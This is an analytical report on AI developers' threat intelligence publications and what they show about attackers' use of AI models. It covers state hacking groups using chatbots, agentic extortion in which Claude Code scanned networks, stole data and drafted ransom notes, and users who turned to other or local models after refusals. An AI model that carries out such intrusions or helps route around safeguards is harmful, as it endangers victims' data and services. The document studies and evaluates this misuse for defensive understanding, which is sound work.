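# AI developers' threat intelligence reports as evidence of offensive cyber capability

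## What a developer threat report is and what it can see

A threat intelligence report is a published account of who is attacking whom and how. Security companies and government agencies have written such reports for many years. In February 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began a narrower series about people who misuse its own AI models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, now also publish reports on misuse of their own models. Google's reports come from the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which also tracks hackers who don't use AI.

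Developer threat reports cover more than hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) also covers propaganda, surveillance, fraud and weapons. The parts about hacking matter beyond the security industry because they are among the few public records of what attackers do with AI models outside a laboratory. The developers select and write these records themselves, based on what their own systems and investigators happen to detect.

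### How a case gets into a report

A case starts when something draws attention to an account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes how several of its cases began. Threat hunting, which means looking for misuse without waiting for an alarm, led investigators to a data extortionist and to a Chinese group that attacked Vietnamese infrastructure. Public reporting by others led them to North Korean IT workers who held remote jobs under false identities, and private exchanges with other organisations added more accounts. Clio, an automated tool that analyses use of Claude while protecting users' privacy, turned up a Russian-speaking malware developer.

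Automated checks can also ban accounts before there is any activity to investigate. When a North Korean group opened four accounts in October 2024, the checks banned two of them before the group had sent any prompts, and the group dropped the other two. Anthropic therefore had to infer the group's plans for Claude from the group's earlier campaigns.

Investigators read the available activity and decide whether it amounts to misuse. A single request is seldom enough to tell. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying some code, that may or may not be innocent depending on the context, so the company's investigators look at patterns of behaviour. Investigators also attempt attribution, a judgement of who is behind the activity, but sometimes decline to make one.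 OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts whose Korean-language users worked at hours and on themes that security researchers associate with North Korea, but wrote that it could not independently attribute them. Anthropic gives each group it catches its own GTG number, whether or not it can identify the group.

The developer bans the accounts and often adjusts its detection systems to catch similar behaviour. It may also share what it has learned with the authorities or other companies. Some of this information takes the form of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that let others detect or confirm an attack. These steps can take weeks. Anthropic detected the activity described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) in mid-September and made it public on 13 November.

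Developers publish only some of the cases they find. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset limited to accounts with enough information to classify their techniques. The selection for full case studies is much narrower. Anthropic describes the ones in its September 2026 report as "the most notable and novel" activity it has found, and says they are not typical misuse. Published cases can therefore establish that something happened at least once, but not how common it is. Some critics suspect a commercial motive, because the companies selecting the cases also sell AI models.

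Readers also see less than the investigators did. The prompts and ransom notes that illustrate Anthropic's August 2025 report are labeled "simulated". They convey what the exchanges were like, but nobody outside Anthropic can check them against the originals.

### The attack lifecycle and MITRE ATT&CK

Suppose a criminal wants to extort money from a small chain of dental clinics. The criminal reads the clinics' website and staff profiles to learn who works there (reconnaissance). A receptionist receives a fake email and types a password into a fake page, which lets the criminal in (initial access). The criminal looks around the network from the receptionist's computer (discovery), then uses another stolen password to reach the server that holds the patient files (lateral movement, or spreading between machines or accounts inside a network). The criminal gathers the files (collection), copies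 them out (exfiltration) and locks the clinics out of their own copies before demanding money (impact). Security specialists call this sequence the attack lifecycle, or the kill chain.

The stage names come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. A tactic is a goal, such as getting into a network, and the catalogue lists techniques for reaching each goal, such as phishing. The edition that Guru and colleagues used has 14 tactics. Investigators at different companies can use the catalogue to describe very different attacks in common terms, and AI developers use it to describe what attackers ask a model to do. For example, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the group attacking Vietnam had used Claude as an assistant in 12 of the 14 tactics over nine months.

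That figure measures breadth and little else. If the dental criminal asked a chatbot for advice on reaching the file server, an analyst could file the request under lateral movement. The analyst would use the same heading if the criminal had told an AI model to reach the server by itself, although the model would then be doing far more of the work. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that ATT&CK has no entry for an AI model that links the stages of an attack together and decides for itself what to do next. The developers also don't all use the same scheme. OpenAI's October 2025 report sorts activity under separate headings written for language models, so readers can't simply add its cases to Anthropic's.

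### What each publisher can observe

OpenAI and Anthropic mainly see their own users' requests, the models' replies, and account details such as the email address used to register. In an ordinary chat, the attacker uses the reply elsewhere, and the company has no record of that use. In 2025, OpenAI could follow a Russian-speaking malware developer through repeated rounds of debugging. But its models had not run any of the developer's tools, and the company wrote that it could not independently verify any activity off its platform.

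A developer can see more of an attack when the attacker uses an agent, which is an AI model that runs tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a human prompt for each. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a computer, and the results go back to the model, which uses them to choose its next step. This is presumably why Anthropic could describe the 2025 extortion case from the first scans to the ransom notes. It also makes reports harder to compare over time. As attackers hand more of the work to agents, developers see more of each attack, and their reports would become more detailed and more dramatic even if the attacks did no more damage.

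Investigators can sometimes tie a session to events outside it, but this depends on luck or on someone else having published first. Malware that Claude had written for the Russian-speaking developer in Anthropic's August 2025 report turned up within two hours on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files. Outside researchers reported that an email address behind one ChatGPT account had also been used to send phishing messages. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and traced them to the website of a fake think tank.

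GTIG has a wider range of sources. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on use of Gemini, GTIG's own research, and investigations by Mandiant, the Google unit that organisations call in after a break-in. GTIG can therefore report on attacks in which nobody used Gemini. The May edition describes a program for exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker when attackers find or use it. GTIG believes that criminals developed the program with an AI model, though probably not Gemini. It had no record of the AI session, so it inferred the use of AI from the structure and content of the code.

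GTIG's November 2026 report, on what it believes to be the first attack that AI ran from end to end, also relies on material the attackers left behind. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that victim data on a staging server, where attackers keep tools and stolen material, suggested the targets were French websites, and that comments in the code suggested the attackers spoke Russian. GTIG did not name a group or state.

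A developer with the record of a session knows what the model did but may have to guess at the damage. Mandiant's responders, who work from the victim's side, can measure the damage, but the tools they recover may show little about which model was used or how much it contributed.

### Four questions about one attack

Suppose now that the criminal in the dental case had used an AI agent. People who argue about such an attack are often answering different questions:

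- **What did the attacker do?** The criminal stole patient files and demanded money for them.
- **What part did the AI do?** It wrote the email to the receptionist and searched the server. The criminal picked the clinics and set the price.
- **What would have happened without AI?** The difference is the uplift: how much more the attacker achieved with AI than the same attacker would have achieved without it.
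- **What could the model do at its best?** This is its capability, meaning what it can do when someone tries to get it to, whether or not any attacker has done so.

A session record answers directly only the question about the AI's part, and only for the model whose session it is.

A developer threat report covers an attacker's actions only as far as they passed through the session, and some of what it contains may be boasting. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes extortionists who broke into an energy company and said they could control the electric-car chargers in its customers' homes. Anthropic correctly presented control of the chargers as the extortionists' claim, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a confirmed outcome.

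Measuring uplift requires comparing an attack that used AI with the same attack without it, which never took place. Investigators have to judge how that second attack would have gone, and the companies use different standards. In October 2025, OpenAI asked whether its models had given attackers novel capabilities that they could not have found in public resources, and saw no evidence that they had. In September 2026, Anthropic defined uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, in speed, scale and depth. A criminal who used AI to finish a month's work in an afternoon would have gained a great deal by Anthropic's definition but nothing novel by OpenAI's test. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two companies' headline findings.

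It is also hard to judge a user's skill from a log of their requests. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that a ransomware seller in Britain appeared unable to build the complex parts of the product without Claude. The seller's constant reliance on Claude makes that plausible, but people also use an assistant for work they could do more slowly themselves, and the log would look much the same in either case.

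A session can show that a model has at least a certain capability, such as finding its way through a real company's network. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a model lacks one, because the attacker may have been clumsy, the model may have refused, or the scaffolding (the code and tools that let a model act as an agent) may have been poor. The cases also rarely involve the strongest models. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The more capable Fable and Mythos models appear in none of its hacking cases, and in only one case of any kind, an attempt at illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's output).

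### What stays out of view

Threat reports don't cover the accounts that nobody catches. Some attackers hide behind stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, which mixed the attack traffic with that of the keys' rightful owners. Anthropic found that campaign, but readers can't tell from its reports how many similar ones it missed.

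OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) also notes that threat actors, the people or groups that carry out or prepare attacks, may use different models at different points in their work. Some of the Chinese-language accounts in OpenAI's October 2025 report had asked ChatGPT about automating tasks with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead or which model they ended up using. When attackers use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machine, there may be no developer with a record of the activity. The system in GTIG's November 2026 case combined leading commercial models with locally hosted ones, according to Otto, so even a developer whose model was used might have seen only a small part of the operation.

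The reports may miss the most competent attackers, since careful people are harder to catch. They may also make ordinary misuse look more advanced than it is, because publishers prefer striking cases. These biases work in opposite directions, and the reports alone don't show which is larger. Trends are even harder to judge because detection changes as well as crime. Guru and colleagues found that riskier accounts made up a growing share of their sample, but acknowledged that better detection may have contributed.

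For the same reason, a publisher not having seen something is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. According to CyberInsider, GTIG said in its September 2026 report that it had not observed attackers running the whole process, from finding a zero-day to exploiting it, autonomously against real targets. Ten weeks later, it announced an attack with no human in the loop. Attackers may have started doing this after the report, or they may have been doing it already without GTIG detecting it.

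### The main reports, February 2024 to November 2026

The verdicts do not always grow more alarming from one report to the next. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, reported that attackers had moved beyond the productivity gains of the previous phase. The February edition, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), discussed productivity gains again in its opening paragraph. OpenAI's later 2026 reports, such as *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* from October, concern covert propaganda, so the table of reports on hacking omits them.

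| Date | Publisher | Headline verdict |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI | State hackers gain little beyond help with ordinary tasks |
| January 2025 | Google | Attackers gain productivity |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | AI models now carry out attacks as well as advising on them |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | No evidence of new tactics or novel offensive capabilities |
| November 2025 | Google | Attackers deploy AI-enabled malware in active operations |
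| November 2025 | Anthropic | First reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI |
| February 2026 | Google | Productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Attackers combine AI with older tools, and sometimes use several models |
| May 2026 | Google | First zero-day exploit that GTIG believes attackers developed with AI |
| June 2026 | Guru and colleagues, for Anthropic | More attackers use AI, and for riskier work |
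| September 2026 | Google, as reported by CyberInsider | Agents coordinate known tools; not yet fully autonomous hacking |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | AI moves from assistant to orchestrator |
| November 2026 | Google, as reported by Otto | First attack run end to end by AI |

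## Chat records of state hackers, 2024 to early 2026: faster work, no new capability

The oldest evidence in the developers' reports consists of conversations between chatbots and hackers whom investigators already knew. Microsoft and Google had tracked state hacking groups for years before ChatGPT existed, so they could look for a group's known servers and accounts among a chatbot's users and find out what the group had asked for. In surveys of this kind between February 2024 and February 2026, investigators repeatedly came to much the same conclusion, that AI helped state hackers work faster but had not let them do anything new.

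### What the groups asked for

The first survey appeared in two parts on 14 February 2024. Microsoft had identified infrastructure that belonged to known hacking groups and passed the details to OpenAI, which closed the matching accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) lists five groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups mostly used OpenAI's models to look up public information, translate, find coding errors and write simple code.

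Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) gives more detail on the same five. Forest Blizzard, part of Russian military intelligence, used the models to research satellite communications and radar. Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked for think tanks and experts on defence, and drafted text for possible use in phishing emails. Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, also generated phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website it had built. Of the two Chinese groups, Salmon Typhoon used the models much like a search engine, and Charcoal Typhoon wanted help with scripts, translations and commands for use after a break-in. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors at the time, 160 of them state groups, and presented these five as a sample.

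In October, OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reported that the company had disrupted more than 20 operations since the start of the year. Most of those it described were propaganda or spam, but three were hacking groups, all of which OpenAI learned of through outside tips. SweetSpecter, which is probably Chinese, had emailed malware to OpenAI employees. Investigators traced the infrastructure behind the emails to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that had asked about known vulnerabilities and subjects that would interest government employees. STORM-0817, from Iran, was building surveillance malware for Android phones. It also seems to have tested a tool for collecting Instagram data on an Iranian journalist who had criticised the government. The third group, CyberAv3ngers, reportedly belongs to the Revolutionary Guard and attacks water and energy systems. It asked which industrial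 equipment was common in Jordan and asked for manufacturers' default passwords.

The broadest survey was Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), which examined what known government-backed groups had typed into the Gemini web application. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place during 2024. Google found hackers from more than 20 countries, including more than 20 groups from China, more than 10 from Iran, nine from North Korea and three from Russia.

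The Iranian groups used Gemini most. APT42, which accounted for over 30% of their use, researched defence experts, looked up publicly known vulnerabilities and polished phishing emails. Google compared the Chinese groups to an IT administrator trying to streamline routine tasks, although the same tasks could help an intruder move through a network or avoid detection. North Korean groups researched targets and worked on malware. They also looked up average salaries and drafted cover letters, probably for the regime's undercover IT workers.

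Most of what the three Russian groups did with Gemini looked harmless. Google did not know why they used it so little. They may have been avoiding American companies that could monitor them, or they may have preferred Russian models, models run on their own machines or another Western chatbot. The count of three is therefore weak evidence of how much Russian hackers used AI.

OpenAI reported in June 2025 on accounts that shared infrastructure with two Chinese groups, Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda. The users improved scripts for scanning networks and guessing passwords, and researched American special forces and military satellite terminals. One user also asked about having a language model read the results of a network scan, choose the next command and repeat the process. This is the basic design of a hacking agent, and no developer reported an attack run that way until months later.

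### Two examples of productivity help

The same June 2025 report covers a Russian-speaking malware developer whom OpenAI did not link to a state. The developer was writing a program that stole passwords and login sessions from web browsers, and had disguised it as a popular tool for video gamers. OpenAI called the operation ScopeCreep. For each small improvement, the developer opened a ChatGPT account with a temporary email address, held one conversation and abandoned the account.

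Apart from questions about keeping antivirus software from interfering, the requests were for help that most programmers regularly need. The developer asked ChatGPT why a piece of code wouldn't connect to a server, and pasted in the code and error message when the malware crashed. Other questions were about making the attackers' server more reliable. The developer already knew a good deal about the inner workings of Windows, and OpenAI judged that the aim was to speed up the work.

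The malware could steal credentials and give the attacker remote access, functions that OpenAI described as "not particularly novel". Samples appeared on VirusTotal, but OpenAI saw no evidence that the program had spread widely. The site that hosted the fake gaming tool took it down. The code and error messages that the developer pasted when asking for help let OpenAI see the developer's tools and live servers.

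The second example is from October 2025, when OpenAI banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts whose users were sending phishing emails to Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. The emails were typically short and formally polite, with the sender posing as an academic or a conference organiser. The users had ChatGPT write in Chinese, English and Japanese, then asked it to adjust the tone, use regional vocabulary or mention a particular institution. They still left implausible contact details in the signatures.

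They also used ChatGPT to write and repair malware, and some of that code resembled a program that the security companies Volexity and Proofpoint had already found in the group's attacks. OpenAI thought the users were competent but unsophisticated. For instance, they discussed encryption in detail but protected their traffic with a single fixed key. OpenAI judged that they gained fluency in foreign languages, quicker routine coding and faster fixes when something failed.

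### What "novel" meant

The publishers' verdicts sound alike, but each compares the hackers' gains with something different.

| Date | Publisher | Verdict | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI | "only limited, incremental capabilities" | Public tools that don't use AI |
| February 2024 | Microsoft | No "particularly novel or unique" AI-enabled techniques | Not stated |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | No "meaningful breakthroughs" in creating "substantially new malware" | Existing malware |
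| January 2025 | Google | "productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities" | Not stated |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | No "novel capabilities or directions" | Anything available from public resources |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | No "new tactics" or "novel offensive capabilities" | Well-known methods of attack |
| February 2026 | Google | No "breakthrough capabilities" | The threat landscape as a whole |

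OpenAI's comparison with public resources will rarely show that a chatbot added capability, because language models learn largely from public text and nearly all of their advice exists elsewhere in some form. That advice can still help people do things they could not have managed with public sources alone. The comparison would clearly show new capability only if a model produced something like a previously unknown software flaw. It does not count help that is new to the attacker but available elsewhere, such as fluent Japanese for a group without a Japanese speaker.

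Google also raised the bar for what it said it had not seen. In January 2025, it had not seen attackers develop "novel capabilities". By February 2026, it had seen them experiment with "novel capabilities" in malware such as HONESTCUE, which has Gemini write part of its code, but it had still not seen "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". A reader who compares only the headlines would miss this change.

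Novelty is also a poor guide to harm. CyberAv3ngers broke into controllers at a water authority in Pennsylvania in November 2023, and OpenAI lists a two-day disruption of water services in County Mayo, Ireland, among the group's recent attacks. OpenAI did not connect either attack to ChatGPT, and it was probably right that ChatGPT gave the group no novel capability. But the group's campaigns often rely on weak or default passwords and well-documented flaws, so it can disrupt a town's water supply without any new capability.

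### Does "nothing novel" mean little uplift?

Some press coverage went further than the evidence. Google had written that it saw no indications of attackers developing novel capabilities. TechTarget reported that the attackers "were unsuccessful in finding novel techniques or vulnerabilities", which implies that they had tried and failed. Fortune (2025) was more careful and reported only that Google had not observed hackers using AI to discover new vulnerabilities or invent new ways of attacking.

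The 2024 findings also apply only to the models of 2024. OpenAI noted that the hackers' behaviour matched tests in which outside security experts had found GPT-4 to be of limited use, and in October 2024 it made the same point about its own assessment of GPT-4o. The match supports the view that GPT-4 was weak at hacking, but it is unsurprising, since attackers are unlikely to get much more out of a model than experts who set out to find its limits. Google's January 2025 survey covered only the Gemini web application, so it couldn't show what the same model could do as an agent with good scaffolding.

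Model refusals may partly explain why these records show no novel capabilities. Microsoft noted that a model refused when Salmon Typhoon asked for potentially malicious code. Google found that Gemini helped with common tasks but answered more elaborate or openly malicious requests with safety messages. Google credited these safeguards with withholding content that would have made attackers more capable. If Google is right, an attacker with an unrestricted model might have got further.

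A refusal may also just send the user elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who tried to plan a covert propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help. The user later returned to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models and that the wider programme ran AI models on its own machines. This case involved propaganda, not hacking, but hackers could also switch to other models.

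Other users divide their work between models from the start. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes Chinese operators who appeared to use its models along with those of another American company. Google saw signs that APT43, a North Korean group, was visiting several public AI tools, but could not tell why. When attackers split their work this way, each developer can truthfully report that its own models contributed modestly, but nobody measures the combined contribution.

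### Reasons to accept the verdict

The surveys do have an advantage over many later case studies, because investigators had followed these groups for years and could compare what the groups asked a chatbot with how they had behaved before. Google noticed that a North Korean group used Gemini to research some companies it had already tried to attack in campaigns that Google had disrupted. Microsoft thought that Salmon Typhoon was following its traditional habits in a new setting. Such evidence is closer to a before-and-after comparison than anything investigators can produce for a criminal they have never seen before, though it still doesn't measure uplift.

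More than one company's records support this verdict. Google studied different users of a different model and, as SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* pointed out, reached the same conclusion as OpenAI and Microsoft had the year before. If AI had produced a breakthrough, there should also have been traces of it among victims. Microsoft sees a great many attacks as a defender, and as of February 2024 it had identified no significant attacks that used the models it was monitoring closely.

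According to Mondaq, outside security experts identified campaigns in 2024 that they believed used AI-written malware, before OpenAI confirmed the practice that October. Their claim was about how the code was written, not about a new kind of attack. The security company Trellix described a campaign against South Korean embassies that overlapped with the Korean-language accounts OpenAI banned in 2025. The campaign used phishing emails and remote-access malware, both long familiar to defenders, and OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware.

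On this evidence, it is fairly safe to conclude that AI gave the known state groups no new kind of attack in 2024. How much it helped them with attacks they could already carry out is a separate question.

### Whether speed and scale count

Google concluded in January 2025 that AI let attackers "move faster and at higher volume", and contrasted this with "disruptive change". The contrast is too sharp, because speed and volume can make attacks more successful. Phishing depends on volume, since one careless recipient in a thousand may be enough. Several of the groups asked about publicly known vulnerabilities, which are useful to an attacker only until the victim installs the fix, so an attacker who needs a day instead of a week to prepare will find more targets still vulnerable.

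Google also compared AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two toolkits that both security testers and criminals use. These toolkits matter to defenders because they save attackers from building everything themselves, so the comparison is less reassuring than Google intended.

But more output doesn't always mean more harm. In 2024, OpenAI found a propaganda operation that used its models to run about 150 accounts on X and Facebook in many languages. OpenAI judged that the same work would once have required a large team, but most of the posts got little or no response.

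Speed and scale are therefore forms of uplift, and so are the "productivity gains" that a report finds. But these gains are much weaker evidence about the limits of a model's capability, since a model can save a hacker hours of debugging without being able to break into anything. The surveys don't show how large the gains were, because none of them measured the time that the hackers saved or counted how many more victims they reached.

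### How long the verdict lasted

In October 2025, OpenAI reviewed more than 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported since February 2024. It found that attackers were still adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. That conclusion was true of OpenAI's own users but already out of date elsewhere. Anthropic had by then detected the espionage campaign that it attributes largely to an AI agent, and in November Google (2025) announced "a new operational phase" of AI misuse.

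Google's next report, in February 2026, was less alarming and described groups that used Gemini for familiar purposes. UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, researched job titles and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies. Iran's APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that the target would be likely to answer. UNC795, from China, used Gemini several days a week for help with code and research, though Gemini refused requests that broke Google's rules.

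Earlier surveys had mostly covered only the chats, but Google could now sometimes link them to later attacks. A group it calls UNC6418 used Gemini to search for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, it sent phishing messages to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Temp.HEX, a Chinese group, compiled information on people in Pakistan and then included similar targets there in its campaign. In these cases, the productivity gains contributed to operations against real people, although the groups might well have found their targets without Gemini.

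There were also early signs of more ambitious uses. APT31, from China, used Gemini to automate the analysis of vulnerabilities in specific American targets and to draw up plans for testing them. UNC795 tried to build an AI tool for auditing code. But Google had found no evidence of attackers using autonomous agents in the wild. Three months earlier, Anthropic had published its account of a campaign that relied on such an agent, though that campaign ran on Claude, not Gemini.

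At least one of the two developments that Fortune had noted as missing in January 2025 had probably arrived by May 2026, when Google reported an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The conclusion that chatbots made known state groups faster without giving them new capabilities remained accurate for about two years, but by autumn 2025 it was no longer true of all attackers' use of AI.

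### OpenAI's missing hacking cases

OpenAI's threat reports from 2026 contain no hacking cases, so they don't show whether the verdict still holds for its own models. The February report covers romance scams, fake law firms that preyed on fraud victims, an attempt to approach American officials and several propaganda operations. One case is called "cyber special operations", the user's term for harassing and discrediting critics of the Chinese government. OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, covers propaganda, as do its August and October reports on Russian and Iranian campaigns.

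This silence is not very informative, because OpenAI has never promised to publish every hacking case it finds. In its first report, it promised to inform the public about state hackers' misuse "when warranted". It may have banned hackers in 2026 without announcing it, shared the details privately with other companies, or held cases back while an investigation continued. It may also have missed some, especially since all three hacking cases in its October 2024 report had depended on outside tips. Hackers may also have moved to other companies' models, leaving OpenAI less to find.

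Some of the difference may be in how OpenAI labeled similar work. In the case involving American officials, accounts that probably originated in China gathered information about people in the United States and wrote emails that seemed meant to win the recipients' trust. OpenAI classified this as "virtual targeting". In 2024 it had classified much the same work by North Korea's Emerald Sleet, which looked for experts and drafted messages to deceive them, as cyber activity.

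## The data extortion case Anthropic reported in August 2025

Anthropic's first hacking cases were much like OpenAI's. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of incidents involving AI, Anthropic found the cases in March 2025 and published them on 23 April. The Hacker News (2025) reported that one user, whom Anthropic considered sophisticated, used Claude to help collect leaked passwords for security cameras and work out ways to try them. Another user, a novice, used Claude to develop malware they could not have written alone, including programs meant to evade security software and keep long-term access to a victim's machine. Anthropic concluded that AI could "potentially flatten the learning curve" for criminals with little technical knowledge.

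The word "potentially" was appropriate because Anthropic could not confirm that anyone had used the tools. Anthropic chose its cases because they "clearly illustrate emerging trends", according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). Among these cases, Claude had the most freedom in a propaganda operation, where it decided when about 100 fake social media accounts should comment, like or share. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had let Claude make decisions inside other people's networks.

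### The extortion campaign, stage by stage

Anthropic calls the hacker GTG-2002. In its announcement of the August report, Anthropic (2025) describes the hacker as "a sophisticated cybercriminal". Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said the campaign appeared to be the work of one hacker outside the United States. Gizmodo reported that it lasted more than three months. A simulated sample of the hacker's instructions includes a request to work in Russian, but Anthropic did not attribute the campaign to any country.

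The hacker gave Claude Code a standing file of instructions with a cover story, preferred methods of attack and rules for ranking targets. Claude Code then scanned thousands of the gateways that organisations use for remote access, looked for weak ones and sorted the results by country and technology. The hacker attacked organisations that these searches turned up, and does not seem to have started with particular victims in mind.

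Anthropic says Claude Code automated the break-ins. But in its November 2025 report, Anthropic adds that the hacker began with compromised VPNs, the connections that staff use to reach an internal network from outside. The hacker may therefore have gained the initial access without Claude, at least for some victims. Once inside, Claude Code mapped the network, identified the most important servers, gathered passwords and advised the hacker on how to reach more machines. When the first attempts to hide the attack tools from security software failed, Claude suggested other ways to hide them.

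The victims included a defence contractor, a financial institution and several healthcare providers. Claude Code extracted bank details, Social Security numbers, patient records and documents covered by American arms-export rules. It organised thousands of individual records and analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand.

The hacker threatened to publish the victims' files instead of encrypting them as a ransomware gang would. Claude wrote a separate note for each victim that cited its finances and number of employees and made threats based on its industry's regulations. The notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties for delay, and appeared on the victims' computers when they started up. Claude also wrote "profit plans" that set out other ways to make money, such as selling the data or blackmailing the people named in it.

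One part of the August report puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and another mentions some above $500,000. It is unclear how many victims paid. The number of victims is also less certain than press coverage suggested. Anthropic's full report said the campaign had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a month, and its announcement said the hacker had "targeted" at least 17. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the scheme had "impacted" them. The newspaper also placed the attacks in the month before the report came out, but Anthropic later said it had discovered the case in June, so many of the attacks probably happened earlier.

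### "Vibe hacking" and who made the decisions

Anthropic called this way of working "vibe hacking", a term it credits to security researchers. The phrase comes from "vibe coding", which Malwarebytes' *Claude AI chatbot abused to launch “cybercrime spree”* (2025) explains as describing the software you want and having an AI model create it. In vibe hacking, the user gives a coding agent a goal, such as finding the valuable data on a network, and the agent works out and runs the commands.

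*Vibe hacking puts chatbots to work for cybercriminals*, an article by the news agency AFP in The Standard, applied the term more loosely to budding criminals who trick chatbots into helping them write malware. The casual name fits them better than it fits GTG-2002, who gave Claude a detailed written method.

The hacker chose extortion as the goal, set the methods and directed the intrusions. Within those limits, Claude decided how best to move through a network, which data to take and how to word the threats. Claude also worked out a suitable amount for each ransom. The hacker could presumably have changed it, but Anthropic doesn't say who made the final decision.

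Accounts of the human's role differ widely. CSO Online's *Anthropic detects the inevitable* described attacks that "entirely bypassed humans". OODA Loop reported that Klein told The Verge Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, Anthropic wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop". Klein's remark and the November description can both be true, since Claude could have worked on every stage while a person directed it, but CSO Online's description is wrong.

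But Anthropic's emphasis changed. In August it presented the case as unprecedented. By November Anthropic was comparing the case with GTG-1002, a more autonomous espionage campaign, which gave it a reason to stress how much the human extortionist had done. It has never published an estimate of how much of the work in the extortion case was done by Claude and how much by the extortionist.

### The ransomware seller

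GTG-2002 seems to have already known how to attack a network. Anthropic makes a bolder claim about GTG-5004, a ransomware seller based in Britain with "only basic coding skills". It says Claude supplied expertise the seller did not have. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The ransomware cost $400, a full kit with a console for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller claimed the products were for education and research.

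Anthropic saw the product start with basic encryption and, as the seller kept directing Claude, gain ways to avoid analysis and stop victims from recovering their files. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not write or repair the core components alone.

But the Russian-speaking malware developer in the same report also relied heavily on Claude to write code, and Anthropic credits that developer with strong knowledge of Windows internals. Readers would need to see what the seller asked Claude to tell the two apart. Anthropic published simulated examples for the North Korean IT workers, including a question about how to use Outlook, but none for the seller.

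Anthropic judged the ransomware to be capable but reported no attacks that used it. Some outside evidence suggests that such a seller could do real damage. According to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, FunkSec was briefly the world's most prolific ransomware group in 2024, despite its apparently limited technical ability. The security company Check Point found that AI had generated much of FunkSec's code. FunkSec's case doesn't confirm anything about GTG-5004, but it makes Anthropic's account more believable.

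### The campaign against Vietnam

The hackers who attacked Vietnam already had plenty of skill. Anthropic saw expertise in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases. It linked them to China because of their methods, use of Chinese and choice of targets. The hackers had Claude write scanning tools, improve their password attacks, analyse what they had found and plan how to move through networks.

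This case is evidence that Claude can help with many kinds of hacking work, because the hackers used it in almost every part of an existing operation. Anthropic describes Claude as an adviser, programmer and analyst, so the hackers presumably ran most of the attacks themselves. They might have got into the same networks without Claude, and Anthropic does not estimate how much longer that would have taken.

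The outcome is also uncertain. In the full report, Anthropic wrote that the hackers "appear" to have compromised major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. In the announcement, it mentioned only "an attempt to compromise" telecommunications infrastructure. The Japan Times, citing Anthropic, reported without either qualification that the hackers had used Claude to compromise all three kinds of target.

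### What a lone criminal could do without AI

Anthropic gave two different accounts of how hard GTG-2002's attacks would have been without Claude. According to the full report, such attacks would be "more difficult and time-consuming" for one person to carry out by hand, but according to the announcement, they would have "required a team of operators". Claude plausibly saved time, but the claim about a team needs more support. Anthropic did not estimate the hours saved or describe an earlier campaign by the same hacker for comparison.

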